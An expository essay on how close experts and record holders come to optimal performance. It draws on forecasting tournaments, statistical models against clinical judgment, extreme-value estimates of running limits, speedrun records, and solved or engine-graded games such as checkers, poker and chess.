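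Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his hunches seem correct.

These conditions explain fairly well when experience will separate experts from novices, but not how close the experts are to the best possible performance. In the fewest-moves event for the Rubik's Cube, a hobbyist who has just learned to solve the cube is very far behind the record holder, who is within about two moves of perfect. The gap between novices and experts, whether large or small, doesn't imply a similar gap between experts and perfect performance.

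### An hour of training and the best 2%

Tetlock's later work showed how much comparing averages can hide. The Good Judgment Project, which he ran with Barbara Mellers and others, recruited several thousand volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, treaties and military clashes, usually with deadlines within a year, and could update their forecasts as often as they liked.

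The organisers assigned some volunteers at random to a training module that took less than an hour. They learned, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different estimates, and to watch for common biases. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock report that the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the untrained in each of the four years. If untrained people averaged 0.20, trained people would have averaged between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain was modest, though large for so little training, and it lasted a whole tournament year.

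Differences between people were larger. After the first year, the organisers picked out the best 2% or so as "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, give them a first-year Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. (They used the version that doubles the score, so on yes-or-no questions these correspond to 0.125 and 0.185.)

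That comparison overstates the superforecasters' skill, because the organisers chose them for their first-year results, and some had been lucky. If luck had been the main reason for their advantage, most of it would have disappeared in the second year, but it grew. Working in teams with other strong forecasters helped them, so not all of the later advantage was individual skill. According to Tetlock and Gardner, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before a question closed than regular forecasters were 100 days before.

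Few superforecasters were professional specialists in the subjects they forecast. Even if specialists and well-informed outsiders are equally accurate on average, a few people can be far more accurate than the average of either group, and the best human forecaster may be someone who was not considered an expert.

### Why a small gap can mislead

Sometimes experts and novices perform equally well because both are close to the best possible performance. An adult can learn in ten minutes how to never lose at noughts and crosses. After that, more practice doesn't help, and a computer can't do better.

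Experts and novices may also tie because both lack the same information. Before the late 1920s, nobody in the West could reliably tell male from female chicks on the day they hatched. If someone had tested poultry farmers against bank clerks in 1920, both groups would have scored near 50%, and the farmers might well have said that day-old chicks all look the same. Yet everything they needed was visible, and Japanese researchers soon found where to look. In other cases, the information is missing from the task itself. If a patient's drawings contain no trace of his brain damage, no judge of the drawings can find it, and only a new source such as a brain scan would help. The judges could then be at the task optimum for drawings, while a machine that also sees the scan does far better.

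Poor feedback has a similar effect. Useful cues may exist, but experts never learn which ones work, so they learn little from long experience. People often need someone to tell them what to look for. Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analysed judgment experiments from 78 papers and found that the most effective feedback was information about the task itself, like that on Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet.

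Finally, the test may miss a real difference between experts and novices. With only 30 drawings to classify, a judge whose true success rate is 67% will often score anywhere from 58% to 75%. A test can also miss a difference by leaving out the part of the job that experts do better, as the chick photographs did.

Suppose novices classify 70% of cases correctly and experts 72%, on a test long enough that the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the highest accuracy anyone could reach with the information given is 75%, experts are close to the limit, but if it is 95%, they are still far below it.

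| | If 75% is attainable | If 95% is attainable |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' avoidable errors per 1,000 cases | 50 | 250 |
| Experts' avoidable errors per 1,000 cases | 30 | 230 |
| Share of novices' avoidable errors that experts have eliminated | 40% | 8% |
| Largest possible cut in experts' total errors | 11% | 82% |

Both columns have the same scores, 70% and 72%, so even a careful comparison of experts with novices can't show which column is right. To find out, we have to test a third competitor on the same task.

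Kahneman and Klein overlooked this when they discussed Tetlock's experts. The experts consistently failed to beat the outsiders, and Kahneman and Klein inferred that long-term political forecasting fails because history is too complex: "The task is simply impossible." But Tetlock had also tested statistical models on his questions, and the better ones were clearly more accurate than any of his groups of people. The outcomes were therefore more predictable from past events than the experts' results suggested. Kahneman and Klein may still be right about forecasts many years ahead, but the tie between experts and outsiders is weak evidence that they are.

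### Formulas that break the tie

A statistical formula can serve as the third competitor. Researchers take past cases with known outcomes, find the weights that best predict the outcome from the available facts, and apply those weights to new cases. If the formula gets 80% where experts get 72%, the task optimum is at least 80%, and the first column of the table is wrong. If it gets only 73%, the optimum could still be well above that, because a better formula may exist.

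Dawes, Faust and Meehl set two conditions in 1989 for a fair comparison between experts and a formula, according to CogSci Summaries. Both must judge from the same data, and researchers must test the formula on cases they didn't use to build it. On the cases used to build it, the formula would look more accurate than it is, because its weights partly fit chance patterns in those cases.

*Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage* (Leli and Filskov, 1984) compared clinicians with a formula based on intelligence-test scores. According to Dawes, Faust and Meehl, experienced clinicians identified 58% of new cases correctly, inexperienced ones 63%, and the formula 83%. The experienced clinicians did no better than the inexperienced ones, and both groups did much worse than the formula. Experienced clinicians who also saw the formula's result got 75%, which Leli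 and Filskov considered comparable to the formula. There were only 24 cases, so the difference between 75% and 83% is two patients.

Bank loan officers came closer to the 72% in the worked example, averaging about 74% correct. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) discusses the experiment, in which 43 loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 had gone bankrupt within three years. Statistical models for the same kind of task had reached about 78% on new firms, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the 60 firms correctly.

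Dawes does not mention a test of that ratio on other firms, so part of its 80% may be luck. Nine of the officers still beat the ratio. If all 43 had been equally good, luck alone would have put no more than about five of them above it, so a few were probably better than the ratio. The formulas showed that the average officer had room to improve, but they did not show much room for improvement in the best ones. The officers also had only five numbers, without the interviews and local knowledge they might use at a bank.

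Across many such studies, formulas usually do at least as well as people. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and neither did better in the other 65. They warn against taking this to mean that experts are foolish. The formulas were often wrong too. They did better mainly because they used weak cues that people find hard to learn, and used them the same way every time.

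### A model of the judge that beats the judge

A formula can outperform experts even if it is derived entirely from their judgments. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. They had worked from 11 scores for each of 861 patients on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's judgments, then used the resulting formula to classify the patients. He did not use the true diagnoses to set the weights, so the formula was only a simplified copy of the psychologist.

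The average psychologist's judgments had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the average copy. By Dawes's count, 26 of the 29 copies did better than the psychologists they were based on.

People are inconsistent, and a formula isn't. A psychologist who is tired or has just seen a very ill patient may judge the same scores differently on Tuesday than on Monday. Those variations have nothing to do with the patient, so they lower accuracy. The copy keeps the psychologist's usual weights and drops the variations. It also drops any good judgment that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something different together. Goldberg wrote the two effects as

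model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's judgments and the true diagnosis. G is the agreement between the judge's formula and the best formula, and Rₑ is how well the best formula predicts the diagnosis. Rₛ is how well the judge's own formula predicts his judgments, so it falls as he becomes less consistent. C measures how much useful information he adds beyond a weighted sum.

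For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency reduces that to 77% of its value, or 0.24, and his subtler judgment adds back about 0.05, which is less than the 0.07 lost. The total of 0.29 is slightly above the 0.28 that Goldberg measured because the inputs are rounded averages.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' judgments of each patient also cancels much of the random variation. The averaged judgment reached 0.35, and a formula copied from it did slightly worse, at 0.33, because little inconsistency was left to remove.

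Dawes collected five such comparisons. In all of them, the copy beat the judge on average.

| Task | Average judge | Model of the judge | All cues weighted equally | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
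| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The figures are correlations with the true outcome. Those in the last column are somewhat too high for the small samples, because researchers chose the weights using the known outcomes. For the students' grades, weights tested on new cases gave a correlation of 0.57.

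In these tasks, formulas that weighted every cue equally did better than copies that used the judges' own weights. Even random weights did about as well as the copies on average, provided each cue counted in the right direction. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at adding them up. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did.

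The loan officers were the only published exception Dawes knew of. They classified 74% of the firms correctly, and copies of them classified 72% correctly. When Goldberg later rescaled some very lopsided ratios before building the copies, 72% of the copies beat their officers. Camerer (1981) concluded in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that copying a judge this way, called bootstrapping, should help slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

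If a copy beats its judge, the judge was performing below the best level possible on the task, because the copy used only information that the judge had. This holds even where experts and novices are tied. But it applies only to that particular judge, and headroom is measured from the best one. Goldberg's best psychologist reached 0.39, well above the average copy but below the 0.44 of a simple formula that combined only five of the 11 scores. On this task there was some headroom above the best of the 29 experts, though less than the average expert's result would suggest.

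It is uncertain how much more accurate the predictions could have been. Even the best weights reached a correlation of only 0.46 with the diagnoses, explaining 21% of the variance. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, returned to this task and found useful rules that no weighted sum can express, so the best possible correlation is probably higher. But when a dean objected that formulas for choosing graduate students predicted little, Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the rest could be predicted. Some of the remaining 79% in Goldberg's task may depend on facts about the patients that a questionnaire doesn't record, and some on mistakes by the doctors whose diagnoses counted as the truth.

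## What do records show about human limits?

Goldberg tested only 29 psychologists, so a larger group might have included someone much better than the best of them. In athletics, thousands of people train seriously for the same few events and officials time them, so statisticians have tried to estimate from the top results how much faster anyone could run.

Some studies estimate the limit by fitting a curve to the records over time and finding the level it approaches, which is as unreliable as it is for practice curves. Others ignore the dates and look at how quickly results become rarer towards the top.

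### Estimating a limit from the top results

Statisticians first turn running times into speeds, so that higher is better. A time of 10.00 seconds for 100 metres becomes 36 km/h. They then choose a high threshold, u, and keep only the speeds above it. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme results, gives an approximate formula for the share of those speeds that exceed u by more than x:

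share = (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale, σ, reflects how far results typically go past the threshold. The shape, γ, reflects how quickly they thin out beyond it. If the threshold is high enough, the formula fits a wide range of underlying distributions. *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana, 2011) explains that results have a finite upper limit if γ is negative and no upper limit if it is positive. If γ is zero, they may or may not have a limit.

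With a negative γ, the share falls to zero when x reaches −σ/γ, so the limit, or endpoint, is

endpoint = u − σ/γ

If σ is 1 and γ is −0.2, the endpoint is 5 units above the threshold. If γ is −0.1, it is 10 units above, twice as far. Yet a sample of 100 results above the threshold would look much the same in both cases:

| Distance above threshold | Results expected beyond it if γ = −0.2 | Results expected beyond it if γ = −0.1 |
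|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 35 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The expected numbers always differ by less than three, and luck alone could easily produce a difference that large. Adding data helps, but slowly. In a bachelor's thesis, *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory*, Gruisen (2017) tested a standard method on simulated data whose true shape parameter, γ, was −0.2. Using the top 362 of 5,000 results, the method gave a 95% confidence interval for γ from −0.355 to −0.139. With σ at 1, the endpoint could then be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.2 units above the threshold, while the true value is 5.

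Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used far more data than earlier studies. They collected 25,244 times by 5,618 male sprinters from 1991 to 2023, taking up to five yearly bests from each man, where earlier studies had used only personal bests. From the fastest 5% or so, they estimated a shape of about −0.20. Their best estimate of the limit for men is 9.56 seconds, only 0.02 below the 9.58 that Usain Bolt ran in 2009. They estimated with 95% confidence that the limit is above 9.49 seconds.

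The paper treats a sprinter's yearly bests as independent draws from a fixed distribution, although sprinters improve and then age. It also describes 9.56 seconds as a time that someone could well beat, since the true limit is as likely to lie below it as above.

### How the estimates for sprinters have fared

Einmahl had been estimating this limit for almost 20 years. He and Magnus first put it at 9.29 seconds in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*, according to a Tilburg University news release. He and Smeets estimated 9.51 seconds in *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory* (2011), using times up to June 2008. They lowered their estimate to 9.36 after adding times up to July 2012, according to *UvT-econometricians* (2012) in Univers, the university's magazine.

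| Estimate for men's 100 metres | Fastest time in the data | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus | 9.77 s | 9.29 s |
| Einmahl and Smeets | 9.72 s | 9.51 s |
| Einmahl and Smeets, updated in 2012 | 9.58 s | 9.36 s |
| Einmahl and He | 9.58 s | 9.56 s |

Bolt's 9.58 was still the world record in June 2026, according to Track & Field News' *mens world records*, so nobody has beaten any of these limits. But the limits differ by as much as 0.27 seconds, while the record fell by only 0.19 seconds over the same period. The first revision made the limit slower even though the fastest time in the data had improved, and the second made it faster again after Bolt's run was added. Denny's *Limits to Running Speed in Dogs, Horses and Humans* (2008), which looked for a levelling-off in each year's best speeds, put the limit at 9.48 seconds.

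A new record can disprove a predicted limit by beating it, but records can't show that a predicted limit is beyond human ability. If 9.29 seconds for the 100 metres is far faster than anyone could ever run, sprinters will keep falling short of it.

### The marathon limit that lasted two years

Einmahl and Magnus applied the same method to the marathon, using the personal bests of 1,546 men. They concluded that men could improve the record by no more than 49 seconds, according to Tilburg University. The record was then Paul Tergat's 2:04:55, so their estimated limit was about 2:04:06. Haile Gebrselassie beat that in September 2008, when he ran 2:03:59 in Berlin (World Athletics, *FLASH!*, 2008).

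Men have since run much faster than this supposed limit. Sabastian Sawe of Kenya ran 1:59:30 in London on 26 April 2026, taking 65 seconds off the previous record, according to World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026). His time was 4 minutes and 36 seconds, or 3.7%, faster than the supposed limit. The record still stood in November, according to Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026). When Gruisen repeated the calculation with times up to May 2017, he estimated that the record of 2:02:57 could fall by about three minutes, to roughly two hours. Sawe beat that record by 3 minutes and 27 seconds.

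The women's estimate has done better so far. It allowed an improvement of around nine minutes on Paula Radcliffe's 2:15:25, and the current record, Ruth Chepngetich's 2:09:56, is about five and a half minutes faster. Tilburg University also named two javelin records that seemed unbeatable in theory, and one of them, Osleidys Menéndez's 71.70 metres, has been broken. Gruisen's table already lists a woman's throw of 72.28 metres.

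Einmahl and Magnus limited their claim in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006) to what is possible with "today's knowledge, material (shoes, suits, equipment), and drugs laws." Changed conditions could therefore explain Sawe's run even if the method was sound. But they do not explain well why the estimate failed in 2008, only two years after the working paper, when marathon shoes had hardly changed, so the estimate was probably too strict from the start.

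Shoes have since gained thick, light foam and stiff plates that save the runner energy. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) cites one estimate that the new shoes cut the top season's-best times in long road races by 0.5% to 2% between 2016 and 2019, and another that they improved the best performances in the major marathons by 2% to 3%. If the second estimate is right, shoes account for more than half of the 3.7%. The first two men in London wore a new model that weighs less than 100 grams, according to NDTV's *Sebastian Sawe's 1:59:30 Masterclass* (2026). Three men beat the old record that day, including Yomif Kejelcha, who came second in his first marathon, so one exceptional athlete can't explain the fast times. Good weather and close competition might have helped as much as the shoes.

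### Building a limit from the body

In *Modeling: Optimal Marathon Performance on the Basis of Physiological Factors*, Joyner (1991) instead calculated a marathon time from three measurements that largely determine how fast someone can run the distance: the most oxygen the body can use per minute, the fraction of that maximum a runner can sustain before lactate builds up in the blood, and how much oxygen he needs to run at a given speed. Physiologists had measured outstanding values of each in top athletes. Joyner combined these values in one imaginary runner, who would finish in 1:57:58.

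The record then was 2:06:50, so an estimate of 1:57:58 must have looked implausibly fast. Thirty-five years later, Sawe's time is still 92 seconds slower. The estimate was for a runner with all three advantages, which no runner had ever combined, whereas Einmahl and Magnus could only use the results of real runners. But it still assumed the running economy of 1991, which energy-saving shoes have improved, so 1:57:58 may turn out to be too slow as well.

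Most forecasts of the first marathon under two hours were too late. Curve fits in Marathon Handbook's *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00* put it between 2029 and 2035. They also estimated the final limit as 1:50:54, 1:52:56 or 1:54:15, depending on which list of past times the researchers used. Significance's *when might we see a marathon world record* forecast that the year's best time would fall below two hours between 2030 and 2037, though perhaps a few years sooner. Péronnet and Thibault came closest, using a physiological model in 1989 to predict a time below two hours by 2028, with a limit of 1:48:25.

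### Why records improve when people don't

The men's marathon record has fallen by more than 21 minutes, or 15%, since Jim Peters ran 2:20:42 in 1952. Human genes can't have changed much in 74 years. Better food and medicine have helped, but records also improve for reasons unrelated to any one person's physical ability.

The simplest reason records improve is that more people take part. Suppose a skill follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and everyone in a group tries equally hard. The best person in a group of a thousand will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. In a group of a million, the best will be 4.86 above, and in a group of a billion, 6.09. If the average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, those are scores of 149, 173 and 191. So when a sport grows from a thousand participants to a million, its record should rise by 24 points, even if the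 participants are no better on average than before.

As the population grows, the record rises more and more slowly. The next thousandfold increase adds 18 points, and going from a billion people to all eight billion adds only about 5. The normal distribution has no upper limit, and its γ is zero, so in this model the record would keep rising slowly for as long as the population grew. A real skill may have a limit that this model doesn't include.

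Selection has a similar effect to a larger population. If coaches can spot children with the right build, a small country can get a result that would otherwise take many more people. In a new or obscure skill, such as the fewest-moves event without backtracking, the record mostly reflects how few people have tried.

Changes in technique and equipment shift the whole distribution of performances. High jumpers cleared the bar face down or sideways until Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympics by going over backwards, and nearly everyone then copied him. Abebe Bikila won the 1960 Olympic marathon barefoot in 2:15:16.

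Records also depend on the rules. Eliud Kipchoge ran a marathon in 1:59:40 in Vienna in 2019, more than six years before Sawe's run, but it didn't count as an official record. He had 41 pacemakers rotating around him, a car that projected a laser line onto the road, and drinks delivered by bicycle, according to Men's Fitness. So a human could run the distance in under two hours while the official record was still above 2:01. Stricter drug testing can also keep old records from being broken. The Tilburg researchers left out times from before 1991 because drug testing had been inadequate, yet the women's 100-metre record, 10.49 seconds, dates from 1988.

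### Speedruns and what players could do with perfect hands

Nobody knows the best possible performance in an athletic event, but video games offer something close to it. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible, and some also build tool-assisted runs. They play the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, where they can advance one frame at a time, go back after a mistake and try thousands of button combinations. They then play back the finished list of button presses at normal speed, which produces a complete run that doesn't depend on reflexes and contains no slips.

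In *Super Mario Bros.*, one of the most heavily contested games, the human record is almost equal to the best tool-assisted run. In September 2023, a player known as Niftski finished the game in 4 minutes 54.63 seconds, the human record at the time. The best tool-assisted run took about 4:54.27, which is about 0.37 seconds, or 0.12%, faster. That run is only the best anyone has built so far, so someone may still find a faster route. But if the current route is close to the fastest possible, the record has flattened because there is almost nothing left to gain. Humans fall much further short of tool-assisted runs in games that require long series of inputs accurate to a sixtieth of a second.

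Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, asked whether the records themselves reveal such a floor. They took 25 speedrunning categories with at least 50 successive records each, 1,731 records in total. The size of the improvements followed a power law:

log(old record / new record) ≈ A × t^β

Here t is the number of the record in the series, not the date. With the average values of A (about 0.083) and β (−0.934), the first improvement is typically around 8%, the tenth 1% and the fiftieth 0.2%.

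The law helps with short-term forecasts. Given the first ten records in each category, their model predicted the size of later improvements with an average error of 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for always predicting no improvement. But the law doesn't establish where the records will end up. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink fast enough that the record approaches a time above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the formula takes the record to zero, which is impossible. The average β is so close to −1 that Erdil and Sevilla couldn't tell which side a typical game is on.

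Suppose β is −1.1 in one game and −1.01 in another, with the same A. After 50 improvements, the record stands at about 76% of its starting value in the first game and 73% in the second. But the formula puts the limit at 43% of the starting value in the first game and 0.02% in the second. Fifty records, more than most sports have ever had, would therefore barely distinguish a game about two-fifths of the way to its limit from one with hardly any limit.

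The same data show that more attempts can't be the whole explanation for falling records. If every attempt were an independent draw from an unchanging distribution, the hundredth attempt would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth a 1 in 1,000 chance. At these odds, 50 records would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Each wait for a new record would also be nearly three times as long as the one before, whereas Erdil and Sevilla found that waits stayed about constant or grew slowly. The players must have been getting better, by practice or by finding new routes and tricks. In a few categories, a record that had been falling slowly suddenly began to fall quickly.

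### Records set by machines

Erdil and Sevilla fitted a similar model to machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. They measured error rates on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), where halving a small error rate counts about the same whether it starts at 10% or 1%. Improvements shrank more slowly than in speedrunning, with a β of about −0.57. They inferred from this that results on the benchmarks were generally still far from the irreducible error.

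The benchmark results are weaker evidence than the speedrun results. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and the data were too sparse to tell a power law from other kinds of slowdown. Erdil and Sevilla expected most benchmarks to have some irreducible error and the trend to change as systems approached it, so a steady trend doesn't rule out a limit that systems haven't yet approached. The data also end in November 2021, before the systems that most people now think of as AI.

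### Digits, cards and flat records

Memory contests show how much a mental record can improve once people compete for it. The student who recalled 79 digits around 1980 practised almost alone, in a laboratory. In 2019, Ryu Song I of North Korea recalled 547 digits, read out at the same rate of one per second. Ben Pridmore memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 26.28 seconds in 2007, and Shijir-Erdene Bat-Enkh of Mongolia did it in 12.74 seconds in 2018.

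They had more rivals than the student, and better methods. Many learn in advance a fixed image for every two- or three-digit number, or for every card or pair of cards, and then place the images along a familiar route in their minds. A 1985 estimate of the limit, even one based on everyone who had ever tried, would have relied on a tiny sample of people using weaker techniques. Extreme-value theory could not have corrected for that, because it extrapolates from the people in the data and the methods they use.

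Even in a popular sport, a record that stands for years may not be near the human limit. Belayneh Dinsamo's marathon record of 2:06:50 stood from 1988 to 1998, and a statistician in 1997 might reasonably have concluded that men were near their limit. The record has since fallen by 7 minutes and 20 seconds. The case for a limit is stronger for Bolt's record, which has stood for 17 years, because Einmahl and He reach a similar conclusion from thousands of other sprinters' times. But these sprinters all train in roughly the same way and race under the same rules, so the evidence supports a limit of about 9.5 seconds only for sprinters like today's. It doesn't show whether a new shoe, a new way of training or a change in the rules would change that limit.

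## How far are the best players from perfect play?

Researchers have computed perfect play for a few games that people take seriously, so we can compare the best players of those games with it directly. We can't do this for the 100 metres, because nobody can work out the fastest possible time. Chess and Go are still too large to solve, but programs now beat everyone at both, so their results show at least part of the gap between the best humans and perfect play.

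### Checkers and Marion Tinsley

Checkers, or draughts on a board of 8 × 8 squares, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and produced a program that can't lose. In work that began in 1989, they computed the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all, starting with one piece and adding one at a time. Their programs also searched forward from the opening until they reached these known positions.

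Marion Tinsley, an American mathematics professor, came close to that standard without a computer. In *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) counts seven losses over thousands of games in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life. (The 2007 paper gives him three losses between 1950 and 1991, but the 1996 count implies five.) The last two came in London in August 1992, against Chinook, a program Schaeffer's team built before solving the game. Tinsley, then 65, still won the match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws.

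That match gives a rough idea of how far he was from perfect play. Against a perfect opponent, his four wins could have been draws at best. With 37 draws and two losses, he would have scored 18.5 points out of 39, or 47.4%, which puts him only 18 Elo points behind. The true gap was probably larger, because a perfect opponent would have exploited mistakes that Chinook missed. Two losses are also too few to estimate a rate well. His lifetime record makes him look slightly better than he was, because most of his opponents played for a draw and seldom gave him difficult problems.

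Tinsley could see further than Chinook in some positions. In a 1990 game, Chinook was searching 20 moves ahead and rated its own position as better when Schaeffer played its tenth move. Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that." Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find that the move lost.

By 1996, Chinook was much stronger than any person. Schaeffer later said in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody alive could beat the full program, though a perfect player could draw. Tinsley had drawn all six games he played against Chinook in a 1994 rematch before he fell ill and resigned the match. In checkers, a perfect machine can outdo a player like him only by winning the occasional game.

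### Chess endings

Chess has been solved only for positions with few pieces. *Performance and Prediction* (2009) describes endgame tables, which list the correct result of every such position and how many moves a perfect player needs to reach it. The tables covered positions with up to six pieces then and cover up to seven now.

Grandmasters' endgame play was less accurate than they had assumed. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged grandmaster Walter Browne to win with king and queen against king and rook, with the moves for the rook's side taken from a table. Players considered this a routine win. Browne started from a position that a perfect player would win in 31 moves, but failed to win within the 50 that the rules allow. The moves from the table repeatedly included defences that human opponents don't try, such as moving the rook far away from its king. Browne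 studied the ending for some weeks, tried again from another 31-move position, and won on the 50th move.

Browne won in 50 moves on his second attempt, 19 more than necessary. His play was far from perfect measured by the number of moves, but he still got the best possible result, because a win in 50 moves counts the same as a win in 31.

Chess experts had collectively misjudged some endings. Thompson's tables showed in 1983 that two bishops nearly always beat a knight, though the win can take 66 moves. Chess books had taught for more than a century that the knight can usually hold a draw.

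### Poker, where perfect play doesn't win the most

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, so perfect play includes bluffing at the right frequencies. An equilibrium strategy can't lose to any opponent on average over both seats at the table. Researchers measure how close a strategy comes to equilibrium by calculating its exploitability, the amount per hand that the best possible counter-strategy would win from it.

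Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, describe a nearly perfect program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a result they first announced in 2015. The program, Cepheus, repeatedly played against itself and shifted towards choices that would have done better in earlier rounds. After 68.5 days on a cluster of computers, its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.)

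The researchers call this "essentially" solved because nobody could live long enough to notice the flaw. Suppose someone plays the best counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. Luck makes the result of a single hand vary with a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the average over a lifetime is uncertain by

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

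at the 95% level, slightly more than the 0.000986 that Cepheus gives away.

Visitors to a website played about 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. To separate skill from luck, the researchers took the 821 players with at least 500 hands, ranked them by their results in half of their hands, and measured their losses in the other half. The best fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the worst fifth lost 225. Someone who folds every hand loses 750, so the best fifth avoided nearly 90% of that loss. But they still lost more than the 50 or so that professionals typically aim to win from a weaker opponent. Nobody checked whether any of these players were professionals.

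An earlier program gives an indirect estimate for professionals. Polaris narrowly lost a match against human players in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008, and both versions later lost to Cepheus at a modest rate. If professionals were about as good as Polaris, they might lose 20 to 30 thousandths per hand. The losses of older programs also show how much a match can hide:

| Program | Loss per hand to the best counter-strategy | Loss per hand to Cepheus |
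|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Cepheus plays the same strategy against everyone, so it doesn't adapt to a particular opponent's weaknesses. An opponent who knew Polaris's strategy exactly could win ten times as much from it as Cepheus does. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than Polaris did, even though an opponent who knew its strategy exactly could win nearly twice as much from it as from Polaris. A professional who loses only a little to Cepheus could therefore still lose heavily to a program tailored to his weaknesses.

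### How an engine grades a move

Nobody has solved chess, so researchers grade human moves with engines, programs that analyse positions. An engine scores each position in pawns, where +1.00 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. The error in a move is the difference between the score after the engine's best move and the score after the move the person played. In an example from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Black's move was 0.19 pawns worse than the engine's best move. The engine isn't perfect, but its moves are on average better than any person's, so it can find most human mistakes.

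People often average these losses over a game and call the result average centipawn loss, a centipawn being a hundredth of a pawn. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out the measure's main weakness, which is that losing half a pawn's advantage matters much less to a player who is already winning than to one in an equal position.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess International Master, reduces this problem by counting a loss for less when one side is ahead. In Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, the adjusted cost of a move that lowers a player's advantage from v₀ to v₁ pawns is

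ln(1 + v₀) − ln(1 + v₁)

as long as the player stays ahead, with a mirror-image formula for a player who is behind. Giving away 0.2 pawns in an equal position costs 0.18 after the adjustment, and giving away 0.2 when two pawns ahead costs 0.07.

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) estimates a player's Elo rating from the quality of their moves, without using the results of the games. It fits two numbers to the moves, one for how well the player distinguishes between moves that differ only slightly in value and one for how reliably they avoid very bad moves. From these, it calculates the average error the player would make on a fixed set of positions from championship games, then converts that error to the Elo rating that usually goes with it. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses Regan's system to look for cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026).

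The method agrees well with ordinary ratings at the top of human chess. When Regan applied it to about 52,000 moves from the strongest tournaments between 1996 and 2012, it gave a rating of 2742, while the players' actual ratings averaged 2760.

Measured this way, the best players look close to perfect. The average adjusted error is 0.088 pawns per move for players rated 2200, 0.069 for those rated 2500 and 0.057 for those rated 2700. But a 2700 player would score about 95% against a 2200 player, so a difference of only about 0.03 pawns per move can decide almost every game.

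Individual games can look even closer to perfect. In his fifth-round win at the 2026 Candidates tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, Javokhir Sindarov chose the same move as Stockfish 18, the leading engine, every time. Regan (2026) confirmed this with his own analysis in *Doing Science Faithfully*. But this was one game out of very many, and top players prepare their opening moves with engines beforehand.

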